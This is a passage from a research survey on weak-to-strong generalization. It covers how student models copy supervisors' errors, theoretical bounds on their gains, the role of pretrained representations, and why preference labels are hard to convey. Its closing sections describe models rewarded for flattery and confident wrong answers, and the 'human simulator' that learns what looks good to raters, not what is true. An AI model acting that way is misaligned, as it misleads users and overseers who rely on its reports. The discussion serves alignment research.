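Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to learn the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least from a limited amount of fine-tuning data. If so, larger students may not keep copying fewer errors when the supervisors are people. GPT-4's pretraining did not specifically prepare it to predict a much smaller model's answers, but it included a vast amount of human writing, and predicting that writing well requires some grasp of what people believe and where they go wrong. A more capable model would probably be better at this, which would make a human supervisor's habits very easy for the student to learn. The intended task is currently easier to learn than the supervisor's errors, but that advantage could then shrink or disappear.

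Some evidence suggests that models can learn to reproduce human mistakes. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) generated wrong answers together with the misconceptions that would produce them, and selected examples in which the two were consistent. Models trained on these examples became better at predicting the wrong answer that a school pupil with a given misconception would give, and at inferring the misconception behind a wrong answer. The second skill is close to what a student model would need to learn a labeller's habits from her labels.

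*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models reproduced specific misconceptions much more often when the training examples showed the intermediate steps and there were enough of them. Without the steps, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30 percent of the time, even with as many as 1,600 examples. Models trained on one misconception also became worse at solving problems correctly, whereas models trained on several kept or improved their accuracy.

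Bare yes-or-no labels may therefore give some protection against complicated human errors, because they omit the steps the labeller took to reach her answer. Written explanations would give less protection. But simple habits, such as preferring the smoother of two summaries, need no intermediate steps and would be easy to learn from labels alone. Both studies trained models on errors deliberately, whereas a weak supervisor's errors are mixed, unmarked, with correct labels. The studies show that models can learn human mistakes under favourable conditions, but not how readily a student would learn them by accident.

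### Mistakes that models already share

A student does not have to learn a mistake from its supervisor if it would have made the same mistake anyway. The wrong label reinforces the answer the student was already inclined to give, and the student has no better answer ready for the labels to elicit.

Goel and colleagues tested whether shared mistakes reduce the gains from weak labels. For each pair of models and each task, they measured how similar the supervisor's and student's answers were before the student trained on weak labels. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors, so two accurate models don't count as similar merely because both are usually right. The more similar the two models were, the less the student gained from training, with a correlation of −0.85.

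Much of that relationship reflects differences in accuracy between supervisor and student. After Goel and colleagues controlled for these, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12 percent of the remaining variation in gains. They point out that this correlation does not show that similarity causes the smaller gains. Testing that would require making a model's errors less similar to another's without changing how capable it is.

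Shared mistakes seem to be common and to become more common as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. On questions with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option substantially more often than the third of the time expected by chance. One pair of closely related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97 percent of the time.

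Adding more supervisors removes fewer errors when the supervisors tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging over several labellers works when their errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out, but shared errors remain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

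### Shortcuts in the training data

Supervisors and students can also pick up the same mistake from their training data if it contains a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that usually goes along with the right answer but does not determine it. In a standard example, a classifier learns to tell cows from camels by their backgrounds, because most photographs of cows show pasture and most of camels show desert. It then does badly on photographs of cows in the desert or camels on grass.

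Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied weak supervisors that had learned from such data. They found that the student's gain over its supervisor depends on the share of minority examples in the supervisor's own training data and their share in the data it labels for the student. In their theory, when the two shares are equal, a student with enough weak labels always outperforms its supervisor. As the shares move apart, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can become negative.

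In one of their cases, 40 percent of the supervisor's training examples come from the minority group, but only 10 percent of the student's do, and the test set has equal numbers of both groups. The supervisor's extra error from the shortcut is proportional to (0.5 − 0.4)², or 0.01. If the student represents the background very differently from its supervisor, its extra error is proportional to (0.4 − 0.1)², or 0.09, which is nine times as large. If the two groups are different enough, this extra error outweighs everything the student gains elsewhere, and no number of additional weak labels will help.

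A fitted model is most reliable on data that resemble its training data on average. When the supervisor labels data with a different mix of the two groups, its errors on one group no longer cancel its errors on the other, and the student learns the error that remains.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets, using up to ten pairs of pretrained vision models and training only the final layer. As the student's data became more balanced, its gain over the supervisor grew if the supervisor had learned from balanced data but shrank if the supervisor had learned from skewed data. Balancing a dataset is a common way to prevent shortcuts, but here the labels came from a supervisor that already relied on one, so adding minority examples added more items with unreliable labels.

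They also tried retraining each student on the items it was most confident about, with a loss that puts less weight on labels to which the student assigns low probability. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor's data were skewed and the student's were balanced, part of the benefit came from dropping minority examples, which brought the minority proportions in the two datasets closer together.

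None of these tests used language, but written data contain similar shortcuts. Summaries that read smoothly may also tend to be accurate when the subject is familiar, so a labeller who has mostly judged familiar subjects can come to rely on smoothness without noticing. If she then labels mostly technical material, where smoothness and accuracy coincide less often, the theory suggests that her reliance on smoothness will harm the student more than her accuracy on familiar subjects would suggest.

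## What the strong model must already know

A student benefits from avoiding its supervisor's mistakes only if it has something better to learn instead. If weak labels work by elicitation, pretraining must already have given the student some representation of what the supervisor meant, and that representation must be salient enough for training on weak labels to elicit it. Burns and colleagues left open how exactly to define salience, but they looked for signs of it in several experiments.

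### Prompts and probes

One sign of salience is that a model needs little help to do a task well. On seven of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning on correct labels with prompting, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a five-shot prompt adds five answered examples. Both kinds of prompting did poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply in the larger models, and in the largest ones five-shot prompting rivalled fine-tuning on many tasks. Five examples can do little more than indicate the task, so these models must already have known how to do it.

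The labels in the prompt still mattered. The models did worse with a weak supervisor's labels than with correct ones, and their results improved with better supervisors. Even so, for the largest students, putting five weak labels in a prompt worked about as well as training directly on weak labels, and sometimes better.

Knowledge of these tasks may be unusually easy to elicit. GPT-4's pretraining data very probably included simple science questions like those in SciQ, along with people's answers to them. Knowledge that goes beyond what people have written would not appear in the data in this form, and Burns and colleagues expect it to be harder to elicit, especially by prompting. But in their experiment on images, models that had learned from images without any category labels still did much better than AlexNet, the older image classifier that supervised them.

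Linear probes show more directly what a model represents, because they work well only if its activations already separate right answers from wrong ones. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained with correct labels on the pretrained model's final activations averaged 72 percent accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels raised the average to 82 percent, so the final activations did not fully separate the answers.

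Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe on correct ones. The probe's accuracy rose to 78 percent, which closed 60 percent of the gap and was noticeably higher than the accuracy of a student trained directly on weak labels. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to find inside the network, even though the student's own outputs did not make full use of them. Because the probe needs correct labels to find those answers, it can measure what the network represents but cannot yet help a supervisor who lacks such labels.

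### Making a concept more salient

If salience limits what weak labels can elicit, increasing salience should improve the results. Burns and colleagues tested this on reward models, where direct training had recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Before using any weak labels, they trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and candidate responses in ChatGPT's comparison data. They included every response, even those people ranked worst, but left out the rankings.

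This extra step, called generative fine-tuning, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improved models trained on correct labels, so the researchers measured the gap against a ceiling model given the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the best point according to ground truth, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4.

The student never saw which response people preferred, so the text must have helped in some other way, perhaps by strengthening distinctions that the model already made between responses. However, people or stronger models wrote some of the responses, which could have given the student information that a real supervisor could not supply. Collecting responses only from weaker models would test this, but Burns and colleagues left that for later work.

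### When disagreement means improvement

Mathematical work states more exactly what the student's representation has to contain. The best-known result comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It concerns tasks where the answer is a number. For any input *x*, let *t*(*x*) be the correct answer, *w*(*x*) the supervisor's answer and *s*(*x*) the answer of the student trained on the supervisor's labels. Let *D*(*f*, *g*) be the average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² over all inputs the task can produce. Then

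*D*(*s*, *t*) ≤ *D*(*w*, *t*) − *D*(*s*, *w*)

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the student's disagreement with the supervisor. If the supervisor's average squared error is 5 and the disagreement is 2, the student's error is at most 3. The inequality rests on three assumptions:

- Pretraining fixes the student's representation, and fine-tuning only chooses a function on top of it. The set of available functions is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also available. Linear functions satisfy this.
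- One of the available functions gives the correct answer to every input.
- Training finds the available function that is closest to the supervisor over all possible inputs.

The proof is geometric. Training selects the function in the student's convex set that is nearest to the supervisor's function, and the correct function is also in that set. The lines from the student's function to the supervisor's and to the correct one therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By an extension of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor's function to the correct one is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student's function to each of them.

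An example shows how much depends on the representation. Suppose the correct score for a summary is 2*a*, where *a* measures its accuracy, but the supervisor gives it 1.5*a* + *b*, where *b* measures how smoothly it reads. The two measures are unrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The table compares three students that can use different features.

| Features the student can use | What it learns | Supervisor's error | Disagreement | Student's error |
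|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5*a* | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy and smoothness | 1.5*a* + *b* | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Smoothness only | *b* | 1.25 | 2.25 | 5.00 |

The student that represents only accuracy cannot copy the supervisor's bias toward smooth prose, and it removes most of the error. The student that represents both features copies the supervisor perfectly, so it does no better than the supervisor. The inequality still holds for this student but guarantees no improvement. The student that lacks the concept of accuracy disagrees with the supervisor most and does worst. Scoring every summary zero would give it a smaller error, 4. This student violates the second assumption, so the inequality does not apply to it.

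A capable language model is most like the student with both features, because it represents both how smooth a text is and how accurate it is. So its advantage over the supervisor must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as short training or a stronger initial bias towards the intended concept.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that can only approximate the correct function. If the best available function has an average squared error of ε, the bound on the student's error grows by a term proportional to √ε. A small gap in the representation can weaken the guarantee considerably, since an ε of 0.01 gives a √ε of 0.1. Training on *n* weak labels instead of unlimited data adds terms that shrink only as *n*^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

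In tests on predicting molecular properties, the student's gain was close to its disagreement with the supervisor, but not always as large as the simple inequality requires. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fats, students trained under eight supervisors all had average errors higher than the supervisor's error minus the disagreement, by between 0.04 and 0.17, so the extra terms mattered. This calculation still identified the best student.

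Another of their experiments reversed the result by cutting back pretraining. A two-layer network supervised an eight-layer student, and both had very little data for learning representations. The smaller network learned the better representation, and the student's disagreement with it then matched the accuracy the student lost, not the accuracy it gained. A developer can measure disagreement without ground truth, but must know something about the student's representation to tell whether the disagreement reflects a gain or a loss. This agrees with Li and Cai's proof that inputs and weak labels alone cannot show whether a student has improved.

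Language models usually train on probabilities with the cross-entropy loss, which the squared-error theorem does not cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the inequality to this case. They measure disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probabilities *p* and *q* of answering "yes" is

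KL(*p*‖*q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Ordinary training puts the supervisor's probability first in the divergence, but the proof needs the student's first. If the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.7 and the student 0.9, the ordinary order gives 0.15 and the reversed order 0.12. Under similar assumptions, a student trained to minimize the reversed divergence has a lower cross-entropy against the truth than its supervisor, by at least the remaining divergence. Its accuracy need not improve, because cross-entropy can fall when a model only becomes better calibrated.

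The usual output layer for yes-or-no questions also breaks the convexity assumption, since the average of two logistic functions is generally not a logistic function. Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this problem by averaging many output layers, and the remaining error shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows. With 100 layers, the gains on language and image tasks were close to those predicted. Their result therefore applies to a training method that developers could adopt, but not to the ordinary fine-tuning used for most weak-to-strong results.

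### What the supervisor cannot represent

The disagreement inequality takes the supervisor's errors as given. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trace those errors to what the supervisor's representation lacks. They again assume that the representations are fixed and that only a linear function on top is trained, using squared error and a penalty on large weights.

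They divide each model's representation into a principal part and a remainder. The principal part consists of the directions that a sample of the available size measures reliably, and only what a model learns through these directions carries over to new inputs. Let *y* be the list of correct answers to the student's *n* training items. The matrix *P*<sub>w</sub> keeps the part of a list of answers that the supervisor can produce from its principal representation, and *P*<sub>s</sub> does the same for the student. With *I* as the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, the average squared difference between the predictions of the student and the strong ceiling is approximately

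‖*P*<sub>s</sub>(*I* − *P*<sub>w</sub>)*y*‖² ÷ *n*

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. The expression *I* − *P*<sub>w</sub> picks out the part of the correct answers that the supervisor cannot produce, and *P*<sub>s</sub> keeps whatever the student could have produced from that part. The part that the supervisor cannot produce is its error, and, as in Li and Cai's account, the student copies as much of that error as it can represent.

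Xue and colleagues illustrate this with a supervisor whose input mixes the correct value *y* with unrelated noise ζ, both with a variance of 1. Its best prediction is about 0.6*y* + 0.49ζ, which has an average squared error of 0.4. The student's principal representation contains *y* but not ζ, so the student predicts 0.6*y* on new items, with an error of 0.16. The missing 0.4*y* is the part of the supervisor's error that the student's representation can express, so the student copies it. On a yes-or-no question that depended only on whether *y* was positive, this student would always be right, because 0.6*y* has the same sign as *y*.

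The same student can match every noisy label in its training data by using thousands of incidental features outside the principal representation. What it learns through these features has almost no effect on new items. Matching wrong labels this way is therefore harmless in this example, but fitting a wrong pattern through the principal representation is not.

This theory also suggests a more exact meaning for a faint concept. If a direction has strength *λ* in the representation and the penalties on fitting add up to *r*, the model keeps the fraction *λ*/(*λ* + *r*) of the part of an answer that lies along that direction. When *r* is 0.1, the model keeps 90 percent of that part if the direction has strength 0.9, but only 9 percent if it has strength 0.01. A concept that lies along the weaker direction is faint in the sense that the model has it, but ordinary training makes little use of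 it.

A student that lacks the relevant concept can get a misleadingly good score. If it can represent neither the correct answers nor anything in the supervisor's labels, it learns almost nothing from either, so the difference from the ceiling is close to zero. The difference can still be large if the student can represent the supervisor's mistakes. For example, the student that represented only smoothness copied the supervisor's preference for smooth prose, but correct labels would have taught it nothing. A small difference from the ceiling is good evidence of successful elicitation only when the ceiling is high.

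Xue and colleagues turned the formula into a measure that needs no labels and tested it on five language tasks with 52 models. In one set of tests, 22 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, supervised a stronger one. In the other, 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B, and the researchers fine-tuned the whole student. The measure correlated strongly with the students' errors in both sets, which suggests the idea has some use beyond linear models. Each set kept the same student and changed only the supervisor, so neither varied how well the student represented the task. To apply the formula to a whole language model, the researchers also had to choose which activations to use, which directions to count as principal and how large a penalty to assume.

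### How correct answers spread to other cases

A student may have difficulty fitting the supervisor's mistakes without getting similar items wrong, whether or not it can represent those mistakes. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use this idea to explain label correction, where the student gives better answers than its labels on items the supervisor labelled, and coverage expansion, where it also does well on items the supervisor left unlabelled.

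One example is a very simple supervisor that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can match all of these labels by using the same two words, so it corrects none of the supervisor's mistakes and learns nothing about the unlabelled reviews. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of sentences may instead treat a review containing "horrible" like a paraphrase that avoids the word.

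The proofs depend on each item having neighbours, such as its fluent paraphrases. A student is robust on an item if it gives the same answer to the item and all its neighbours. The main condition, called expansion, requires large groups of items in one category to have enough neighbours in another. For label correction, the two categories are the correctly and wrongly labelled items that share one correct answer. If a student is both correct and robust on a large enough share of the correctly labelled items, the neighbours of those items must include more than *c* times that share of the wrongly labelled items.

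Suppose 1,000 reviews are positive and the supervisor labels 800 of them correctly. Suppose also that a fully robust student gets 720 of those 800 right, or 90 percent. If *c* is 0.8, at least 72 percent of the 200 mislabelled reviews are neighbours of those 720. Because the student is fully robust, it must get those 144 right too. It therefore makes at most 136 errors, compared with 200 in the supervisor's labels.

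The theorem bounds the student's error using its disagreement with the weak labels, which a developer can measure. Let *α* be the share of wrong labels, which must be below half, and *u* the share of items on which the student is not robust. Then

student's error ≤ disagreement + *α*(1 − 3*c*/2) + 2*αu*/(1 − 2*α*)

The disagreement and the non-robust items together must also stay below a limit, which is 32 percent of the items in this example. If the student corrects 144 wrong labels and makes 80 new errors, the disagreement is 22.4 percent and the bound is 18.4 percent, below the supervisor's 20 percent. If *c* is 0.4, the bound rises to 30.4 percent and no longer guarantees an improvement. With *c* at 0.8, the guarantee also fails if the student is not robust on 5 percent of the reviews, because the bound is then 21.7 percent. Lang and colleagues relax the robustness requirement to agreement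 with most neighbours, but this requires a stronger form of expansion.

Groups of unlabelled items must have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the incorrectly labelled items, though groups below a small threshold *q* are exempt. If the student is robust on the unlabelled items, its error on them is at most the larger of *q* and (disagreement − *cα*) ÷ (*c*(1 − 2*α*)). With the numbers above and a *q* of 5 percent, the bound is about 13 percent.

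On real film reviews, Lang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a pretrained sentence representation. The labels were wrong for 11 percent of the negative reviews they covered, and the student was wrong on at most 4 percent of those reviews in five runs. For the positive reviews, 33 percent of the labels were wrong and the student's error reached 35 percent. On reviews without labels, the student's worst error rates were 16 percent for negative reviews and 29 percent for positive ones. The measured *c* was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, so it correctly distinguished the class where the student improved on its labels from the class where it did not. Finding the smallest *c* exactly takes too much computation, so these values come from a search that could have missed a smaller one.

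Systematic human errors can break the expansion condition. The person who chooses the smoother of two summaries when the subject is too technical for her would also get a paraphrase of that pair wrong, because it is just as technical. Her wrong labels therefore have few correctly labelled neighbours. The student can correct them only if its representation puts technical and familiar pairs close together when they share the same kind of inaccuracy. A student that represents accuracy only weakly may instead group pairs by subject or style, and correct labels on familiar subjects would then have little effect on how it judges technical pairs.

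### Examples with easy and hard cues

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) describes how a student could learn to handle examples that its supervisor labels badly. In this account, an example may contain easy cues, which both models can use, and hard cues, which only the student can use. The supervisor labels examples with easy cues fairly accurately but does badly when there are only hard ones. Examples that contain both are the useful ones, because the supervisor gets them right from the easy cue and the student can learn from the same labels how the hard cue relates to the answer. The student can then apply the hard cue to examples that have no easy one.

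The overlap density is the share of training examples that contain both kinds of cue. If 500 of 10,000 examples contain both, the student effectively has 500 good examples for learning the hard cue, no matter how many others the supervisor has labelled. For the summaries, the overlapping examples could be pairs on a familiar subject that also contain the kind of error the student must later find in technical pairs.

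Shin and colleagues' theorem adapts the expansion condition to neighbours that link examples containing both easy and hard cues to examples containing only hard ones. Suppose that, on hard-only examples, the supervisor is wrong 40 percent of the time and the student disagrees with it 40 percent of the time. If *c* is 0.9, and the student disagrees with the supervisor or is not robust on 10 percent of the correctly labelled examples with both cues, its error on hard-only examples is at most about 15 percent. Overlap density does not appear in this bound, but Shin and colleagues argue separately that a student needs enough overlapping examples to learn the hard cue.

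Real examples don't have their cues labeled, so the researchers had to estimate which ones contained both easy and hard cues. They assumed that examples with low supervisor confidence contained only hard cues, then searched the rest for those with the most similar representations. They used Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters to supervise Llama3-8B on 19 language datasets, training linear probes and varying the estimated overlap from 0 to 100 percent. The student's accuracy generally rose with the overlap. It stayed below the supervisor's on some datasets, was about equal or slightly higher on others, and came close to the ceiling on still others.

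Part of this variation comes from the amount of data. When nearly all of the training set must consist of overlapping examples, a dataset with few of them yields only a small training set. In an artificial experiment where the researchers knew the cues, the student improved most on hard-only examples, as the theory predicts.

Overlapping examples cannot help if the student lacks the concept, because it has no hard cue to learn. If the student represents the concept only faintly, it would presumably need more overlapping examples before it could use it. The theory also describes the supervisor's performance on hard-only examples by an error rate alone. If those errors follow a rule, such as preferring smooth prose, the student may learn that rule before it learns the hard cue. Cues in real language data are unlikely to divide neatly into those the supervisor can use and those it cannot use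 at all.

### What pretraining supplies

These theories mostly take the student's representation as given. Yao and colleagues examine how pretraining makes it suitable. In their simplified model, each input is a list of *d* random numbers. The inputs vary more along one direction, *v*, than along the others, and *λ* is the strength of this extra variation. The correct answer depends only on the input's position along a target direction, *v*\*. The overlap between *v* and *v*\* is *ρ*, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. Pretraining finds the direction of greatest variation in unlabelled inputs, and fine-tuning starts from that direction.

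Without pretraining, a student in this setting makes almost no progress even with correct labels. A random starting direction overlaps with the target by only about 1/√*d*, or 0.01 when *d* is 10,000, which is too small to detect amid random noise. The proof covers difficult concepts, whose labels show no linear or quadratic trend, and assumes the number of training examples grows in proportion to *d*.

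The main theorem applies when pretraining brings the overlap with the target above a threshold *τ*. For this, *λ* must be large enough for pretraining to detect the direction, and *ρ* must be large enough for that direction to be relevant. For example, if *τ* is 0.7 and there are *d* pretraining examples, *λ* must exceed about 1.7, and when *λ* is 3, *ρ* must be at least 0.78. If the concept is faint, *λ* is too small. If it is absent, *ρ* is too small, however much other structure the model has learned.

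When these conditions hold, the expected squared distance between the student's direction and the target after *T* training steps is at most

*kD*₀ + (1 − *k*)*D*<sub>∞</sub>

plus a term that vanishes as *d* grows. Here *D*₀ = 2 − 2*τ* is the bound at the start, and *k* = (1 − *δμ*/*d*)<sup>*T*</sup> shrinks as training continues, where *δ* sets the step size and *μ* measures how steeply the loss rises around the target. The floor is *D*<sub>∞</sub> = 7*δG*/*μ* + 2*φ*²/*μ*², where *G* bounds the random noise in the training updates and *φ* bounds the distortion from the supervisor's systematic errors. Smaller steps reduce the first part of the floor but not the second. The theorem also assumes that *φ* is small enough to keep the student near the target.

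The bound limits the student's distance from the truth but does not by itself prove that the supervisor is further away. It also holds only if pretraining has already brought the student's starting direction close to the target, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for three common types of network function. In simulations, students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away, so the proved condition is much stricter than necessary. Real models also learn many concepts at once during pretraining, and the one a supervisor wants will rarely be the strongest.

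The language-model experiments covered 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, with one-billion-parameter models as supervisors. For roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots, students trained on weak labels did not outperform their supervisors. The accuracy of linear probes on a snapshot predicted how well its student would do, and on one harmlessness dataset it accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in student performance between Pythia snapshots. Probe accuracy was a better predictor than loss on new text, the usual measure of pretraining progress. Some of this relationship follows from the design, because each student was a linear layer on a frozen network.

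Awano and Suzuki allow fine-tuning to change the student's features. They model a reward as a sum of components, each depending on a single direction within a region of *s* dimensions that pretraining has identified. After about *s*<sup>3/2</sup> training steps, which is the number of examples described earlier, a fixed share of the neurons for the target component point almost exactly in the right direction.

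In this theory, a fainter concept corresponds to a larger region, and doubling *s* multiplies the number of examples by about 2.8. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, that number exceeds 10,000 once *s* passes about 460, and the proved advantage over learning without the pretrained knowledge disappears. If the region does not contain the right direction, the concept is absent and the theorem gives no guarantee.

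The theorem also requires the supervisor's neurons to point almost exactly in the target direction already, and the supervisor's errors limit how precise the student can become. The student still surpasses its supervisor by learning the target component while keeping other components that the supervisor never had. A second result guarantees that the student keeps these components if they occupy more neurons than the target component or carry less weight in the reward.

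Awano and Suzuki prove that standard fine-tuning can overwrite related components before it learns the target. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a region of 128, their weak-to-strong method reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target in 10,000 steps and left the other component intact. Standard fine-tuning had not finished learning the target after 20 million steps, and neurons for the other component had drifted towards the target.

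The comparison depends more on the training procedure than on who supplied the labels. In the paper's weak-to-strong method, the student generates nearly all its training inputs from the relevant region, and the method transforms the supervisor's scores before using them. Direct training on a fixed set of weak labels does neither, so it is in some ways closer to the standard fine-tuning that fails in the paper's proof. The paper includes no experiments on language models.

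Their theory offers an explanation for the gains from generative fine-tuning on reward models. Training on relevant text could concentrate the student's activity in the region that contains the wanted concept, and the student would then locate that concept more precisely from weak labels. The same training could also pull neurons for other concepts towards that region, where learning from the weak labels is more likely to change them.

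## Why preferences and moral judgements are harder to convey than facts

Copied mistakes and weakly represented concepts can impair transfer on any task. Preferences and moral judgements are harder still to convey because the reference answers are also people's judgements. A reward model's test set contains choices by the same kinds of people who labelled its training data, so both sets reflect the same habits.

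### When the reference answers are opinions

To create Anthropic's HH-RLHF, one of the most widely used preference datasets, crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In some conversations they picked the more helpful reply, and in others they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. They used their own ideas of what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their choices only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

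Other projects report higher agreement. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) screened their labellers for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and those who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public gave the same verdict on 70 percent of 209 comparisons and opposite verdicts on 4.5 percent. In the rest, one group saw a difference and the other called a tie.

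Agreement of 63 percent could arise in very different situations. If every comparison had one right answer, and researchers and crowdworkers chose it independently and equally often, each group would be right about three times in four. Agreement would also be 63 percent if the groups always agreed on 26 percent of comparisons and had unrelated tastes on the rest. A student should learn to correct the labels in the first situation, but in the second there is mostly nothing to correct.

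Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why annotators disagree about which response is better. In two datasets with several labels per comparison, they found real disagreement on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Differences over length contributed to 38 percent of the disputes in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14 and 24 percent. Most disputes therefore seem to reflect taste or an unclear request. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, though, so distinguishing taste from error is partly a matter of judgement.

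Reward models tend not to reflect these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that scored one response above the other by about as much on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even when the training data included every individual label. A supervisor like this would give its student confident labels on questions where people disagree.

Some of the disagreement disappears when people get clearer instructions. While building *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, researchers argued with their 70 crowdworkers over whether an incorrect answer could count as harmless and how an assistant should discuss gun control. After the researchers replaced their overly simple criteria, agreement rose over two months from between 60 and 70 percent to between 88 and 92 percent. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers used a shared list of values to code 200 preferences from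 HH-RLHF. Their agreement score was 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, but they were naming the values each preference expressed, not choosing the better reply. High agreement also shows only that people applied a definition consistently, not that the definition was good.

Disagreement makes preferences harder to predict, but random disagreement doesn't by itself lower the performance gap recovered (PGR). Suppose a supervisor, student and ceiling score 70, 75 and 90 percent against perfect reference labels. If a random quarter of the test labels are wrong, the measured scores become 60, 62.5 and 70 percent. The PGR is 0.25 either way, although the smaller gap between supervisor and ceiling makes it harder to measure precisely.

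Shared bias affects the PGR differently. Suppose raters choose the better response in 80 of 100 pairs and a longer but worse one in the other 20. A ceiling model that learns this habit can score 100 percent on the raters' labels, but a student that always picks the better response scores only 80. If the supervisor scores 75, the student's PGR is 0.2, even though it has learned exactly what the developers wanted. A low PGR on preferences could therefore come from a failure to learn good judgement or from a failure to learn the raters' habits.

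Neither problem easily explains the results on ETHICS, where students did worse than their supervisors. The ceiling models, which were trained on the reference labels, did well there, so those labels must be fairly consistent. These results more likely stem from how the students learned from the weak labels.

### Mistakes that raters have in common

People who judge responses also tend to make some of the same mistakes, and a model can learn to predict them. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. At one stage about 20 people had supplied roughly 80 percent of the data, so a habit shared by a few of them could affect much of the dataset.

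The resulting reward models also tended to favour confident answers. In one test, a person asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance and suggests a web search, while the other gives a polished explanation with several errors, including a total of 270 electors when there are 538. The reward model scored the polished reply much higher. All three comparisons that it got wrong with high confidence were of this kind. However, researchers had written the polished reply, and the reward model had been trained only on replies from language models, so the result may partly reflect its handling of unfamiliar text.

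Flattery has a similar effect. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of HH-RLHF by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimizing a model against reward models trained on such data sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

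Length is probably the easiest of these habits for a small supervisor to learn. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that small language models often learn simple features such as length from preference data instead of higher-level human values. Suppose people prefer the longer reply in 60 percent of pairs, and a supervisor always picks the longer one. The supervisor will score 60 percent, and a student that learns the same rule will score the same and recover none of the gap.

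This could explain much of the low PGR that Burns and colleagues found on ChatGPT's preference data, but it is still a conjecture. A test would compare students trained on pairs of equal length with students trained on ordinary pairs. Length is also only partly a bias, since a longer reply may be more complete, and the disputes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 show that people differ over how much detail they want.

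### Good responses and responses that look good

If raters make predictable mistakes, their labels fit at least two concepts, "good" and "looks good to the rater". *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes the same kind of choice between the direct translator, which reports what the AI system knows, and the human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from camera footage. Christiano and colleagues point out that the human simulator is in a sense the correct account of the labels, because a person produced them by looking at the footage.

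When the truth is known, researchers can use cases that fool people to test whether a model has learned what is true or what people would say. An ordinary preference test can't distinguish what is better from what raters would choose, because the reference answer is whatever the rater chose. A perfect human simulator would therefore score 100 percent. To make the distinction, researchers would need better judgements than the original raters gave, perhaps from experts with more time.

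The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals for detecting a human simulator by examining the reporter's activations. A simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, so researchers could train a second model to predict human behaviour from those activations, and suspect a simulator if they helped a lot. This is harder to apply to preferences, because the activations of a model that has learned what people value will also help predict what they choose.

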